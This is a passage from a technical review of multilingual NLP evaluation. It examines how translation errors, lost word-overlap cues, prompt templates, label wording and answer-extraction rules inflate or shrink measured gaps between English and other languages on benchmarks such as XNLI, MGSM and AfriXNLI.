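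One person judged these 100 pairs, and that person had helped edit the Slovak test translations. We also can't assume the 5% holds for XNLI's Hindi, which had different translators. Still, the exercise shows that a raw matching rate can badly understate the quality of the labels. Unfortunately, nobody did the same sorting for Hindi and Urdu.

The wording of the annotators' task also matters. For *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), two bilingual people per language judged whether the original label was still correct for 50 translated benchmark items in each of Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. They rejected one or two labels per language, or 2% to 4%. People who see a debatable label may accept it even if they would have chosen another, so this method is likely to miss some faults that fresh labelling would catch. The translations were also different, which is another reason not to compare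 the 4% directly with Agrawal and colleagues' figures.

Replacing the annotators with a model doesn't solve the problem. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), a language model classified requests as harmful or harmless. It gave a translation and its English source the same label 92.6% of the time, but it labeled only 88.7% of the English requests correctly. The paper treats the result as a rough indication, because without human labels nobody can separate the model's labeling errors from translation errors.

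### Comparing human with machine translation

Comparing scores is another way to look for bad translations, and it needs no new labels. If a model does much better on a machine translation of the English items than on the human translation, the human translation may be at fault. Agrawal and colleagues propose this as a quick check for anyone building a test set.

They ran it on all 14 XNLI languages, using several versions of XLM-R. The table below shows the version trained on English pairs that they had translated into Spanish and back. This back-translation raised its scores slightly. The gaps are in percentage points, measured from its score of 89.2% on the original English.

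| Language | Human translation | Machine translation | Machine translation, then back into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 14.5 | 10.3 | 3.8 |
| Urdu | 13.6 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| Hindi | 9.6 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| French | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude from the last column that earlier work greatly overestimated the gap, since the Swahili gap falls from 14.5 points to 3.8. But the back-translated items are in English, so the model never reads Swahili. The 3.8 points measure how much two rounds of machine translation degrade a text. They leave out tokenising and understanding Swahili, which may well be most of the real difficulty.

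The team included the back-translated items for comparison with the translate-test method, in which they translated the human Swahili version into English. The model scored 85.4% on the back-translated items and 74.9% on the translate-test items. Both texts are in English, so the model's command of Swahili cannot explain the 10.5-point difference. But the difference may overstate the harm done by the human translators, because a translation program can reverse its own output more easily than a person's freer wording. This would favour the back-translated items even if the human translations were excellent.

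Machine translation into Swahili is the fairer comparison, because the model still has to read Swahili, and it leaves a gap of 10.3 points. Replacing the human translation with a machine translation therefore removes less than a third of the Swahili gap, but more than half of the Urdu gap. The retranslation by Upadhyay and Upadhya also helped Urdu much more than Swahili, but both teams used Google Translate, so the results are not fully independent.

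Even this comparison may overstate the harm done by human translation, because part of the improvement may come from the more literal wording of machine translation. French gives a rough estimate of this effect, since the XNLI team's check found that human translation did almost no harm to the French labels, yet machine translation still narrows the French gap by 2.1 points. If easier text accounts for about two points of the improvement in every language, then better labels and clearer sentences account for around two points in Swahili and five in Urdu. This correction is crude because literal translation may not help equally in all languages.

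The problem may also be worse for inference than for other tasks. When Agrawal and colleagues ran a similar check on translated questions from a reading test, they found no sign of damage in Hindi. They suggest that classification tasks like XNLI are more vulnerable because translators translate the two sentences in each pair separately, without knowing which label the pair has to keep.

### Evidence from prompted models

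XLM-R is an old encoder, and most of the evidence on how translation errors affect instruction-tuned models comes from other tasks. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions machine-translated into 20 European languages. They used language models to mark translation errors, then examined how eight instruction-tuned models answered each item.

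Some translation errors changed the task. A Danish translation replaced "a shorter distance" with "a shorter stopping time". The French translation of a question about morality rendered "wrong" as *faux*, which means factually false.

Models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation contained an error. This estimate controls for faults in the English question, whether the same model solved it in English, and differences between languages, datasets and models. Among items that the model had solved in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. According to GPT-5.2, the annotating model that agreed best with professional translators, 63% of the answers to translated questions were for items with at least one error. Thellmann and colleagues estimate the overall loss at about 4.3 points.

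Errors were common, but most did not change the outcome. The result is a correlation, and sentences that are hard to translate may also be hard to answer for other reasons. The errors hardly affected the ranking of the models, because they lowered all the scores by similar amounts, so the ranking is still useful for choosing a model for Danish. They do still affect the measured gap between Danish and English, because the English text has no translation errors.

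### A repaired mathematics benchmark

Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) went further in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* and repaired MGSM, a benchmark of 250 English school mathematics problems with whole-number answers, professionally translated into ten languages. They tested 11 models on the original set and found what looked like a familiar gap, except that the worst language was often French. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French.

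Part of the reason was the program that read the answers. It followed a widely used script that deletes commas, treats a dot as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. This works for English, but French can use a dot to separate thousands, so a model that correctly answered 2.000, meaning two thousand, was recorded as answering 2.

Peter and colleagues replaced the script with one that takes the last number in the reply and ignores separators. They also converted Bengali digits, which some models used when answering in Bengali. These changes to answer extraction alone raised the Bengali score of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, from 45.2% to 86.4%.

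The questions had faults as well. One English problem asks how many girls are *not* in the girl scouts, but the German version asks how many are. Another says that every second glass costs 60% of the price, which became "each additional glass" in German. A model that calculates correctly from the German gets a different number from the English answer. Some English problems were also unclear, such as one that asks how long a job will take without saying whether to answer in minutes or seconds. The team changed 22 of the 250 English questions.

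For GPT-5, the two kinds of repair had these effects:

| Repair | English (%) | French (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 80.0 | 17.6 |
| Number reading only | 97.6 | 90.0 | 7.6 |
| Questions only | 99.6 | 88.0 | 11.6 |
| Both | 99.6 | 98.4 | 1.2 |

The gap in the last row amounts to three questions. The model was the same in the first row and the last, so nearly all of the apparent French deficit came from the test. After the repairs, no two languages were more than two points apart for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

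The smaller models did not catch up in the same way.

| Model | Language | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 20B | Swahili | 22.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Swahili | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Swahili | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Telugu | 17.6 | 7.6 |

These models answered the same repaired questions as GPT-5, and their answers were extracted in the same way. Their remaining gaps are therefore much better evidence of real weakness in Swahili and Telugu than the original scores were. Newer models of this size can also have large gaps, at least in languages that MGSM does not cover. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), a related benchmark, Qwen 3.5 27B scored 98.4% in English, 77.0% in Amharic and 73.8% in Igbo. Translation faults may explain some of this gap. But in Peter and colleagues' tests, repairing the questions never raised a score by more than ten points, so the faults would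 have to be unusually bad to explain all of it.

#### Does the repair favour strong models?

Peter and colleagues focused their translation checks on questions that most of the strong models failed in a given language. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate these questions again, then tested whether the models could solve them. If not, they repeated the process or reworded the English question.

Revising translations until strong models succeed will produce high scores for those models. Suppose a Telugu question is translated correctly but uses a difficult construction. If the models fail it, it goes through the same process as a mistranslation and may come out in simpler Telugu, which would hide a real weakness. The team's own data support this concern. When they had a model classify the changes, the most common kind improved clarity and precision, ahead of corrections to wrong values.

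For weaker models, the bias can go in the opposite direction. One German question had "Thursday" where the English had "Tuesday". Most models inferred the intended meaning and solved it, so the procedure missed the error, and the team found it only by reading the question. A weaker model might not make that inference. Any such errors left in the test would make the smaller models' remaining gaps look too large.

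The selection cannot explain the whole improvement, though. The new number reading applies to every answer, regardless of which questions the models failed, and it accounts for 10 of the 16.4 points by which GPT-5's French gap shrank. The question repairs also helped models that scored well below the best. Gemma 3 27B gained 5.2 points in German, where number reading made no difference, and only 1.6 in English. Real errors in the German questions would explain the difference, although simpler wording could also have helped.

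Bilingual reviewers could settle most of this by checking all 250 questions in each language without knowing which ones the models had failed. Reviewing that many questions would take a few days per language.

Repairing XNLI by the same method would be riskier. A person can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem to find out whether the model or the question is wrong, but annotators reject between 10% and 29% of the existing inference labels even in English. If editors rewrote each pair until the leading models agreed with its label, they would partly be fitting the test to those models' tendencies. The Slovak procedure is slower but safer because people choose the labels first and someone then examines every disagreement.

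## When translation changes the surface cues

An accurate translation can lower a model's score even when the label is still valid. Many inference pairs contain hints that let a model guess the label without working out how the sentences relate, and translators change these hints without knowing they exist. Researchers use the term "translation artifact" for a surface pattern that translation adds or removes, changing a model's answers even though the meaning is the same.

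### Hints in the English pairs

The best-known surface cue is word overlap. A crowdworker asked to write a hypothesis that follows from a premise can delete part of the premise, so entailed hypotheses tend to repeat its words. A model trained on such pairs may learn to predict entailment whenever the words match.

HANS, an English test set, exposes this shortcut with pairs such as "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" and "The actor encouraged the lawyer". Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise doesn't entail it. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that the small English encoder BERT-base scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but only 9.5% on pairs of this kind. The HANS score varied a lot between runs, but 9.5% is far below the 50% expected from random guessing between HANS's two labels.

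Negation is a cue for contradiction, because adding "not" is an easy way to contradict a sentence. This cue survives translation fairly well, since Conneau and colleagues found it in every XNLI language. In the Basque version, Heredia and colleagues found that *ez* ("no" or "not") makes up 1.61% of the words in contradictory hypotheses but only 0.33% of those in neutral ones.

Together, such hints let a classifier beat chance (about 33%) without the premise. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a classifier based only on which words occur in the hypothesis predicted 64% of the labels in Bowman and colleagues' dataset correctly, and BERT predicted 72%. The same classifiers scored higher on hypotheses written by GPT-4, at 82% and 88%, so replacing crowdworkers with a language model doesn't remove the problem.

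Separate translation can weaken the overlap hint. Here is an invented pair in which the premise entails the hypothesis:

| Language | Premise | Hypothesis | Hypothesis words also in the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | The old car broke down on the way to the store. | The car broke down. | 4 of 4 |
| Spanish | El viejo coche se averió de camino a la tienda. | El auto se estropeó. | 2 of 4 |

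*Coche* and *auto* both mean "car", and both Spanish verbs mean "broke down". Neither translator made a mistake, and any Spanish reader would accept the entailment. But only *el* and *se* still match, so a model that relies on matching words has little basis for predicting entailment. XNLI makes such mismatches likely because its premises and hypotheses were translated separately.

### Training on translated pairs

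Artetxe and colleagues tested whether such changes affect scores by training models on text that had gone through the same process. They fine-tuned the English encoder RoBERTa and XLM-R large on several versions of MultiNLI. One was the original English. They made others by machine-translating the pairs into Spanish or Finnish and back into English, handling premise and hypothesis separately. They also trained XLM-R on the Spanish and Finnish translations themselves. All versions had the same number of examples, and a repeated premise got the same translation each time, so any improvement could not come from having more data.

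RoBERTa reads only English, so the team tested it on XNLI's other languages by machine-translating the items into English. Its average rose from 77.7% with the original training data to 82.3% with the pairs that had gone through Finnish, a gain of 4.6 points. XLM-R read the test languages directly. Its gap, calculated here from the scores for each language, also shrank:

| Training pairs for XLM-R | English (%) | Average of the other 14 languages (%) | Gap |
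|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 90.4 | 80.4 | 10.0 |
| English, back-translated through Finnish | 89.5 | 82.7 | 6.8 |
| Finnish, machine-translated | 90.2 | 82.9 | 7.3 |

The back-translated pairs are all in English, so the model can't learn Thai or Urdu from them, but training on them raised the average in the other languages by more than two points. Finnish, the language used for the back-translation, isn't in XNLI. The model apparently benefited from exposure to translated text, whatever the language.

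The benefit of training on translated data disappeared when the test text was original. On XNLI's English items, the original training data gave the best results for both models. On Artetxe and colleagues' Spanish-written pairs, XLM-R scored 81.0% with the original English training data and between 80.8% and 81.4% with the translated versions. Training on machine-translated Spanish, the language of the test, gave only 81.3%. When professionals translated the same pairs into English, translated training data helped again, raising RoBERTa's score from 78.7% to 80.5%.

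On English stress tests, training on pairs back-translated through Finnish raised RoBERTa's score from 64.9% to 80.6% on items with misleading word overlap, and from 59.1% to 67.8% on items with distracting negation. But its score fell from 72.9% to 56.6% on antonyms and from 65.7% to 57.2% on numerical reasoning, so the higher XNLI scores don't mean that the model had become better at inference in general. Machine translation probably garbled some antonyms and numbers in the training pairs, and a model trained on them may learn to ignore such details.

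### Too few entailments

If lost overlap is the cause, models should miss entailments in particular, and XLM-R did. With the original training data, it predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English items, close to the true share of one third, but for only 27.0% of the translated items. It predicted neutral for 37.8% of the translated items. After training on back-translated English, it predicted entailment for 33.1% of the translated items.

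Artetxe and colleagues then corrected this bias directly in the classifier, which scores each label and picks the highest. For each language, they added a constant to each label's score, chosen so that the model picked each label a third of the time. For example, if a Spanish pair scored 1.9 for entailment and 2.1 for neutral, adding 0.4 to the entailment score would change the answer to entailment. The correction raised XLM-R's average from 81.0% to 82.4% with no further training. The model trained on back-translated pairs had little bias left, and the same correction added only 0.1 points.

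Artetxe and colleagues chose the constants using the known label shares of the same items they then scored, which they call a form of cheating. The adjustment is still useful for diagnosis, because it shows that at least 1.4 of the lost points came from the model predicting entailment too rarely overall, which a few constants could correct without improving its understanding of any sentence.

The link to word overlap is less certain because Artetxe and colleagues inferred the loss of overlap rather than counting it. Mistranslation could produce the same pattern. Heredia and colleagues found that the most common kind of error in machine-translated Basque items turned entailments and contradictions into neutral pairs, for which "neutral" is the correct answer. Training on back-translated pairs might then help by teaching the model to overlook small changes in meaning, which would also fit the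 model's poor results on antonyms.

Both explanations may hold, but the stress tests and a comparison with question answering suggest that overlap plays some role. Artetxe and colleagues found no clear gain from translated training data on two question-answering test sets in their original target languages. The translators of both sets had seen each question with the passage containing its answer, so they could keep the wording consistent. When the team machine-translated one of these sets into English, translating questions and passages separately, the translated training data gave a small but steady gain.

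### Starting from Spanish

The Spanish-written pairs also allow a test in the opposite direction. These are the scores of XLM-R trained on original English:

| Items | English (%) | Spanish (%) | English minus Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, written in English | 90.5 | 85.5 | 5.0 |
| New set, written in Spanish | 77.5 | 81.0 | −3.5 |

The model does better in whichever language the items were first written in. On the second set it loses 3.5 points in English, the only language used in its inference training. The new items are harder overall, so only the differences within each row are comparable.

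A rough calculation separates the two effects. Let *e* be the advantage of English over Spanish and *o* the advantage of original text over a translation. If both are the same for the two sets and simply add up, then

*e* + *o* = 5.0 and *e* − *o* = −3.5,

which gives *e* = 0.75 and *o* = 4.25. On these assumptions, less than a point of the five-point XNLI gap comes from the difference between English and Spanish. The rest comes from comparing an original with a translation.

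For XLM-R trained on English back-translated through Finnish, the same calculation gives *e* = 0.6 and *o* = 2.6. Adapting to translated text removes over a third of the original's advantage. Translation errors could account for some of the remaining advantage, since training can't restore information that a translator has dropped.

Artetxe and colleagues conclude that XNLI overestimates the gap, and that moving from original to translated text can matter much more than moving between languages. Their results support this well for Spanish but don't show it for languages with less training text. XLM-R scored 17.6 points lower in Swahili than in English with the original training data, and still 13.7 points lower after training on machine-translated Finnish. Nobody has run the reversed test with items written in Swahili, so it is unknown how much of the remaining gap reflects a real weakness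 in the model's Swahili.

### Basque with fewer hints

Heredia and colleagues told the writers of their native Basque items to be creative and not to rely on negation for contradictions. In the resulting set, the negation word *ez* is almost as common in neutral hypotheses (0.37% of words) as in contradictions (0.45%). Contradictions overlap with their premises about as much as entailments do, whereas in the translated sets entailments overlap most.

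| Model | Machine-translated (%) | Edited translation (%) | Native (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large XLM-R, trained on English pairs | 75.4 | 81.1 | 73.8 |
| Large XLM-R, trained on machine-translated Basque | 79.9 | 83.8 | 76.4 |
| Multilingual BERT, trained on English pairs | 57.9 | 60.1 | 52.4 |
| Latxa, prompted | 47.8 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| BLOOM, prompted | 47.5 | 49.5 | 49.8 |
| XGLM, prompted | 46.7 | 48.1 | 46.5 |

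Every fine-tuned model lost between 7 and 12 points from the edited translation to the native set. The results for each label point to the lost hints as the cause, though the local subject matter of the native items could explain part of the drop. For the XLM-R model trained on Basque, the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false answers for a label, fell by about 12 points for entailment and about 7 for each of the other labels. Losing the overlap hint would be expected to hurt entailment most, but there is no obvious reason why local subject matter would.

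Heredia and colleagues also compared training languages, and their results resemble the Spanish ones. They fine-tuned the smaller XLM-R on the original English pairs and on machine translations of them into 14 other languages. Twelve of the 14 translated training sets beat the original English one on the machine-translated Basque test, but none did on native Basque. The contrast is clearest for Arabic, which was 2.2 points ahead of English on the machine-translated test and 3.4 behind on the native one. Arabic is equally distant from Basque in both tests, so the type of text must matter. The native set is small, so any single difference is uncertain, but all 14 comparisons on it favored English.

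The translated Basque test probably contains weaker hints than the English original but stronger ones than the native set. If so, a fine-tuned model's score on the translated test exaggerates the gap with English and also overstates how well the model handles inference in Basque.

The three prompted models' scores barely changed between the edited and native sets. Heredia and colleagues attribute this to the models not being fine-tuned, so they never learned the hints from labelled pairs. That may be right, but the models got only about half the items correct, little better than guessing, so their scores had little room to fall.

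### Prompted models

Instruction-tuned models might be less sensitive to surface cues, because they don't need fine-tuning on inference pairs before a test. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested several chat models on English pairs. GPT-4 answered all the misleading overlap pairs from HANS correctly, but its accuracy fell to 73.5% when the hypothesis was an unbroken piece of the premise, as in the premise "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" and the hypothesis "The senators contacted the artists".

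Negation caused a larger drop. When Yuan and colleagues added irrelevant truths such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses, GPT-4's score fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The odd wording probably explains some of this drop, because the score also fell to 67.4% when the researchers repeated phrases like "and red is red" five times in a pair, without negation.

Examples in the prompt can make models rely on overlap again, a risk that the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) also describes. With three example pairs in the prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the misleading overlap pairs fell from 83.8% to 38.7%, while GPT-4's hardly changed. All these models are now old, and Yuan and colleagues tested only English.

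Evidence from newer models is indirect. Chomphooyod and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B only the hypotheses from SEA-NLI. On the easier part, its F1 score fell from about 87 to 24 in the local languages and 21 in English. A model that sees no premise should answer neutral, and always doing so gives about 17 if the labels are balanced and the score is an average over the three labels. The result therefore suggests that Gemma doesn't guess from the hypothesis when it has no premise. Chomphooyod and colleagues conclude that the dataset is robust against simple hints because the scores are below the 33 expected from random guessing, but showing that the hypotheses contain no hints would require training a classifier on them.

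Madaan and colleagues left instruction-tuned models to later work, but they examined 40 MultiNLI pairs that the untuned Llama 3.1 405B got wrong. All 40 were open to more than one interpretation, so surface cues seem to cause few of a strong model's mistakes on ordinary English pairs. Such cues may still help the model reach correct answers, but this check could not detect that because it covered only errors.

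*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest current evidence on translated pairs. They tested 25 open models, fine-tuned to give a probability for each possible answer, on the same 100 XNLI items in English and ten other languages. The models averaged 91.2% in English, 81.2% on XNLI's human translations and 87.1% on new translations by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Changing only the translation cut the average gap from 10.0 points to 4.1. The gap fell from 14.4 to 5.0 in Vietnamese but hardly changed in Spanish and German.

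GPT-6 Astra translated each premise together with its hypothesis and was instructed to keep names and terms consistent. This should preserve repeated words, so the result is what the overlap explanation predicts. But the new translations may also contain fewer errors or follow the English more closely, and Du and colleagues consider closeness to the English a plausible cause. They didn't measure overlap, and no native speaker checked the translations. The models' training data is also mostly undisclosed. If it includes inference pairs, the models could have learned the surface cues as the older encoders did.

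The 10.0-point gap on human translations is the same size as XLM-R's in 2020, although these models are at least about fifty times larger. The items and languages differ, so this may be a coincidence. Still, if the gap mainly measured how well models know the languages, six years of progress would probably have reduced it.

Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, had a language model rewrite exam questions that had been translated into Chinese, making the wording more natural but keeping the content the same. Scores rose by about 10 points on the questions with the most traces of English and didn't improve on those with few. Moving away from the English wording helped on the first set of questions, whereas Du and colleagues suspect that staying close to it helped in their case. Both could be true, since a translation can use words consistently without being clumsy,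 and exam questions have no premise and hypothesis whose words could match.

The evidence on instruction-tuned models is thin. These models clearly react to wording, and translation can change their scores considerably, but none of these studies varies only the word overlap in translated pairs. Such an experiment would take fairly little work. Editors could take a few hundred human-translated pairs and restore each repetition that the English had, for example by changing *auto* to *coche*, while leaving everything else the same. If an ordinary chat model then found more entailments without reporting more false ones, the lost overlap probably caused it to miss them before.

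### Keeping or removing the hint

Artetxe and colleagues make three recommendations for test design, and each would affect the hints differently. If teams write original items in every language, writers in one country may leave stronger hints than those in another. If teams write the items in a language other than English and then translate them, that language gains the advantage English had, so comparisons are fairest among the translated versions, which then include English. Translating whole documents from English should preserve more of the repeated words, but English would still be the only original version.

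Church (2025), in *Comparable Corpora*, lists the loss of word overlap among the distortions that translation introduces, and calls that overlap crucial to the task. Artetxe and colleagues mention the opposite view in a footnote. Researchers usually consider high overlap in entailed pairs a flaw in the English data, so a translation that reduces it may improve the test. On this view, the English score is inflated by word matching, and the Spanish score is closer to what the model can infer.

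The measured gap is the same on either view, but the remedy is different. Asking translators to repeat words would narrow the gap, but only by giving every language the same shortcut. Rewriting the English hypotheses with synonyms would narrow it by removing the shortcut, so the scores would measure inference better.

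## How prompts and answer reading change the gap

To test a prompted model, the tester writes instructions around each premise and hypothesis, decides which words count as answers and picks a rule for turning the reply into a label. These choices can affect the gap more than the translation does. For one model, changing only the instructions moved the gap from 7 points to 32.

### Five templates for the same items

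Adelani and colleagues wrote five prompt templates for AfriXNLI, with slots for the premise and the hypothesis. All five are in English, whatever the language of the pair. The scores below are for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on the same 600 pairs in each language. The African mean covers the 15 new translations and the Swahili translation from XNLI.

| Template | What the prompt asks for | English (%) | African mean (%) | Gap |
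|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entailment, contradiction or neutral, in a short instruction and again in a closing question | 58.5 | 43.6 | 14.9 |
| 2 | "True, False, or Neither?" after the hypothesis | 66.5 | 44.9 | 21.6 |
| 3 | One of the three label names, for a pair described as being "in English" | 86.2 | 54.2 | 32.0 |
| 4 | One of the three label names, from "an expert" in NLI and in the named language | 58.5 | 51.5 | 7.0 |
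| 5 | Whether the claim is true, false or inconclusive | 77.3 | 50.9 | 26.4 |

Template 4 gives the smallest gap, but mostly because accuracy in English drops so much. The model answers 166 fewer of the 600 English items correctly than with template 3, while the mean for the African languages falls by only 2.7 points. Accuracy under template 4 is higher in Oromo (61.0%) than in English (58.5%), but this doesn't mean the model understands Oromo better. The drop in English could come from wrong judgements or from correct replies that the marking rule scored as wrong, and accuracy alone can't separate the two.

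Adelani and colleagues print Template 3 with the words "in English", but *AfroBench* (2023), a larger collection of tests for African languages, prints it with a slot for the language's name. If "in English" did appear above every pair, including the Wolof and Zulu ones, the description was false for every language except English. Template 3 still produced the highest mean score on African languages of the five templates.

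The choice of template can also change which model has the larger gap. GPT-4o-mini has a larger gap than Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with template 3 (32.0 points against 26.5), but a much smaller one with template 4 (7.0 against 29.6).

### Which gap to report

There are several ways to reduce these five results to one figure.

| Method | English (%) | African mean (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best template for each language | 86.2 | 55.1 | 31.1 |
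| Template 3 for every language | 86.2 | 54.2 | 32.0 |
| Template 4 for every language | 58.5 | 51.5 | 7.0 |
| Average of the five templates | 69.4 | 49.0 | 20.4 |

Picking the best template for each language estimates what the model can do after someone has tuned the prompt for that language, so it comes closest to comparing ability. A fixed template is the better guide for a company that plans to use one set of instructions for all its users, provided it tests those instructions. The average estimates what to expect from a template picked at random from this pool. It depends heavily on the pool, and leaving out template 4 would raise the average gap from 20.4 to 23.7 points.

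When prompts are tuned for each language, the best of many scores is partly luck. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond English*, tried 12 versions of an XNLI prompt on GPT-3.5. The instructions, the sentence pair and any examples were each in English or the test language. Swahili scored about 46% with everything in Swahili, about 57% with everything translated into English and 73% with the best of the mixed versions. English scored 69%, so the Swahili gap is about 23, 12 or −4 points, depending on the version.

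That last figure is not very reliable. Mondshine and colleagues used 250 items per language, so each score has a standard error of about three points, and English had no comparable range of mixed versions to choose from. It would be fairer to choose the template using development items and report the score on the test items. AfriXNLI has 450 development pairs per language that could be used to choose the template.

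### The language of the instructions

English instructions might favour English because models have usually seen far more instructions in English than in other languages, and because only the English items match the language of the instructions. Translating the instructions removes this mismatch but adds a new source of error, since a clumsy translation makes the task harder to understand.

On XNLI, the language of the instructions seems to have a small effect on average. Mondshine and colleagues correlated it with GPT-3.5's scores across their prompt versions and found correlations between −0.04 and 0.12 for the 11 languages, none of them statistically significant. The large differences between whole prompts must then come from particular combinations, from chance or from both. An older study of models without instruction tuning, *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021),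 found that an English XNLI template beat native ones for Chinese and Hindi, but the native template did clearly better for Spanish.

Recent studies of other tasks also disagree on whether English prompts work better. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) had models grade texts in Spanish and Basque, and English instructions consistently gave better results than translated ones. English prompts also did better in *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), which tested Gemma 3 27B and a Qwen model on emotional reactions. But in *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025), English system prompts did slightly worse than prompts in the language of the question, and accuracy varied more between languages.

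The most likely reason for the disagreement is that no general rule exists. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared nine prompting strategies on four open models in 27 languages and found that the effects depended on the model, the task and the language. Testers therefore have to run both versions to know whether English instructions are widening a gap.

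For some languages, there is no translated version of the prompt to run. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) needed the sentence "The following is a sentence in [Language]" in 101 languages, but could not produce a full translation for 14 of them. An NLI instruction would be even harder to translate because of its technical label names.

### The words for the labels

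Few people use "entailment" in conversation, so many testers replace the label names with ordinary words. The table that links each label to an answer word is called a verbaliser. A common English verbaliser uses "yes" for entailment, "no" for contradiction and "maybe" for neutral.

Translating even three answer words can go wrong. *Enhancing Cross-lingual Natural Language Inference by Soft Prompting with Multilingual Verbalizer* (2023) took its answer words from bilingual dictionaries, and the Turkish word for contradiction came out as *hiçbir*. This means "no" as in "no car", whereas a Turkish speaker would answer a question with *hayır*. The models in that study were trained to produce the chosen words, so they could learn to use an odd one. A model that is only prompted gets no such training, so it would be less likely to produce the odd word and more likely to miss contradictions.

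A human translator can also produce an unnatural answer choice. One Spanish template in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) ends with *Verdadero, Falso, o Ninguno?*, a word-for-word translation of "True, False, or Neither?". *Ninguno* usually means "none", and a Spanish speaker would hardly use it to say they were unsure whether a statement followed.

Using letters as answers avoids most of the difficulty of reading translated answer words. *P-MMEval* (2024) uses A for true, B for inconclusive and C for false, translating the words but keeping the letters the same in every language. The model must return its letter in JSON, a strict format for computer-readable data. This makes marking uniform but adds another instruction, and models tend to follow instructions less reliably outside English.

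### Examples in the prompt

Solved examples show a model what an answer should look like, so they may help most when the instructions alone don't make the task clear. When Adelani and colleagues added five examples in the test language, Gemma 2 27B gained 13.2 points on AfriXNLI and Llama 3.1 70B gained 10.7, while GPT-4o gained nothing. Without examples, Gemma and Llama had scored only 42.8% and 38.0% in the African languages, probably in part because they misinterpreted the task rather than because they couldn't infer.

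The examples need not be in the test language. In Mondshine and colleagues' data, English examples were correlated with slightly higher XNLI scores in Thai, Bulgarian, Hindi and Urdu, although no correlation was stronger than 0.14. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) uses English instructions and label names with six examples in the test language. In such a set-up, the English items are again the only ones with a prompt in a single language.

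### Comparing label probabilities

A tester with access to a model's probabilities can get an answer without having the model generate text. The tester calculates how probable each answer label is as the continuation of the prompt and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. Every item then gets a valid answer, so a model can't lose points for replying in the wrong language or format.

The drawback is that a label's probability depends on how the tokeniser splits it. If a label consists of *n* tokens, then

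P(label) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × … × P(token *n* | all earlier tokens).

Suppose the word for "yes" is a single token with probability 0.30, and the word for "no" is two tokens with probabilities 0.40 and 0.50. The probability of "no" is the product, 0.20, so the program selects "yes". Some programs correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which for "no" is √0.20, or about 0.45. With this correction, the program selects "no", although the model and the item are the same.

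Splits of this kind are common outside English. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) ran its label words through ten tokenisers, and nearly all split the Korean word for "no" and the Hindi words for "yes" and "no". A split does little harm if the first piece makes the second almost certain. It matters more when the first piece also begins other words, or when a program reads only the first token.

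Another method fills in a template once for each label and chooses the label whose whole text the model assigns the highest probability. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) did this on XNLI with a separate template for each language. The template in *Improving In-context Learning of Multilingual Generative Language Models with Cross-lingual Alignment* (2023) places a word such as "Yes" or "Also" between the premise and the hypothesis. The result then depends on how natural that word sounds at the start of a sentence, which will differ between languages for reasons unrelated to inference.

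Forcing a valid answer can also hide a complete failure. Under AfriXNLI's template 1, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.3% in English and averaged 33.3% in the African languages, so its gap was zero. A model gets the same score by choosing one label every time. With template 2 it reached 50.2% in French and 36.6% in the African languages, so the languages were not equally hard for it. The zero gap under template 1 is a floor effect, in which differences between languages disappear when all the scores are near chance.

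Adelani and colleagues scored open models by comparing label probabilities, but scored closed models from their written replies because the providers did not release those probabilities. The average scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on African languages therefore come from different methods, which may explain some of the difference between them.

### Reading written answers

When the model does write a reply, a program has to find the label in it. *Better to Ask in English* (2024) used prompts in English, Bangla, Hindi or Urdu but always kept the label names in English. Its program searched each reply for one of these names and recorded "None" if it found nothing. The table shows how different rules would score four replies to a neutral item.

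| Reply | Must equal "neutral" | First English label in the reply | Last English label in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | Right | Right | Right |
| The answer is neutral. | Wrong | Right | Right |
| This is no contradiction, so it is neutral. | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| neutre | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Under a rule that accepts only English labels, a model that answers in French, as in the last reply, would get credit for contradictions because *contradiction* is spelled the same in both languages. In German and Spanish, it would get credit for *neutral* for the same reason. The rule therefore lowers scores in these languages by different amounts, and it would give no credit to a model that translates the labels into a language with another script.

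A rough formula shows the size of the problem. If the model judges a share *a* of the items correctly in both languages, and the program can read a share *r* of the replies regardless of whether they are correct, the false gap is

G(l) = *a* × (*r*(English) − *r*(l)).

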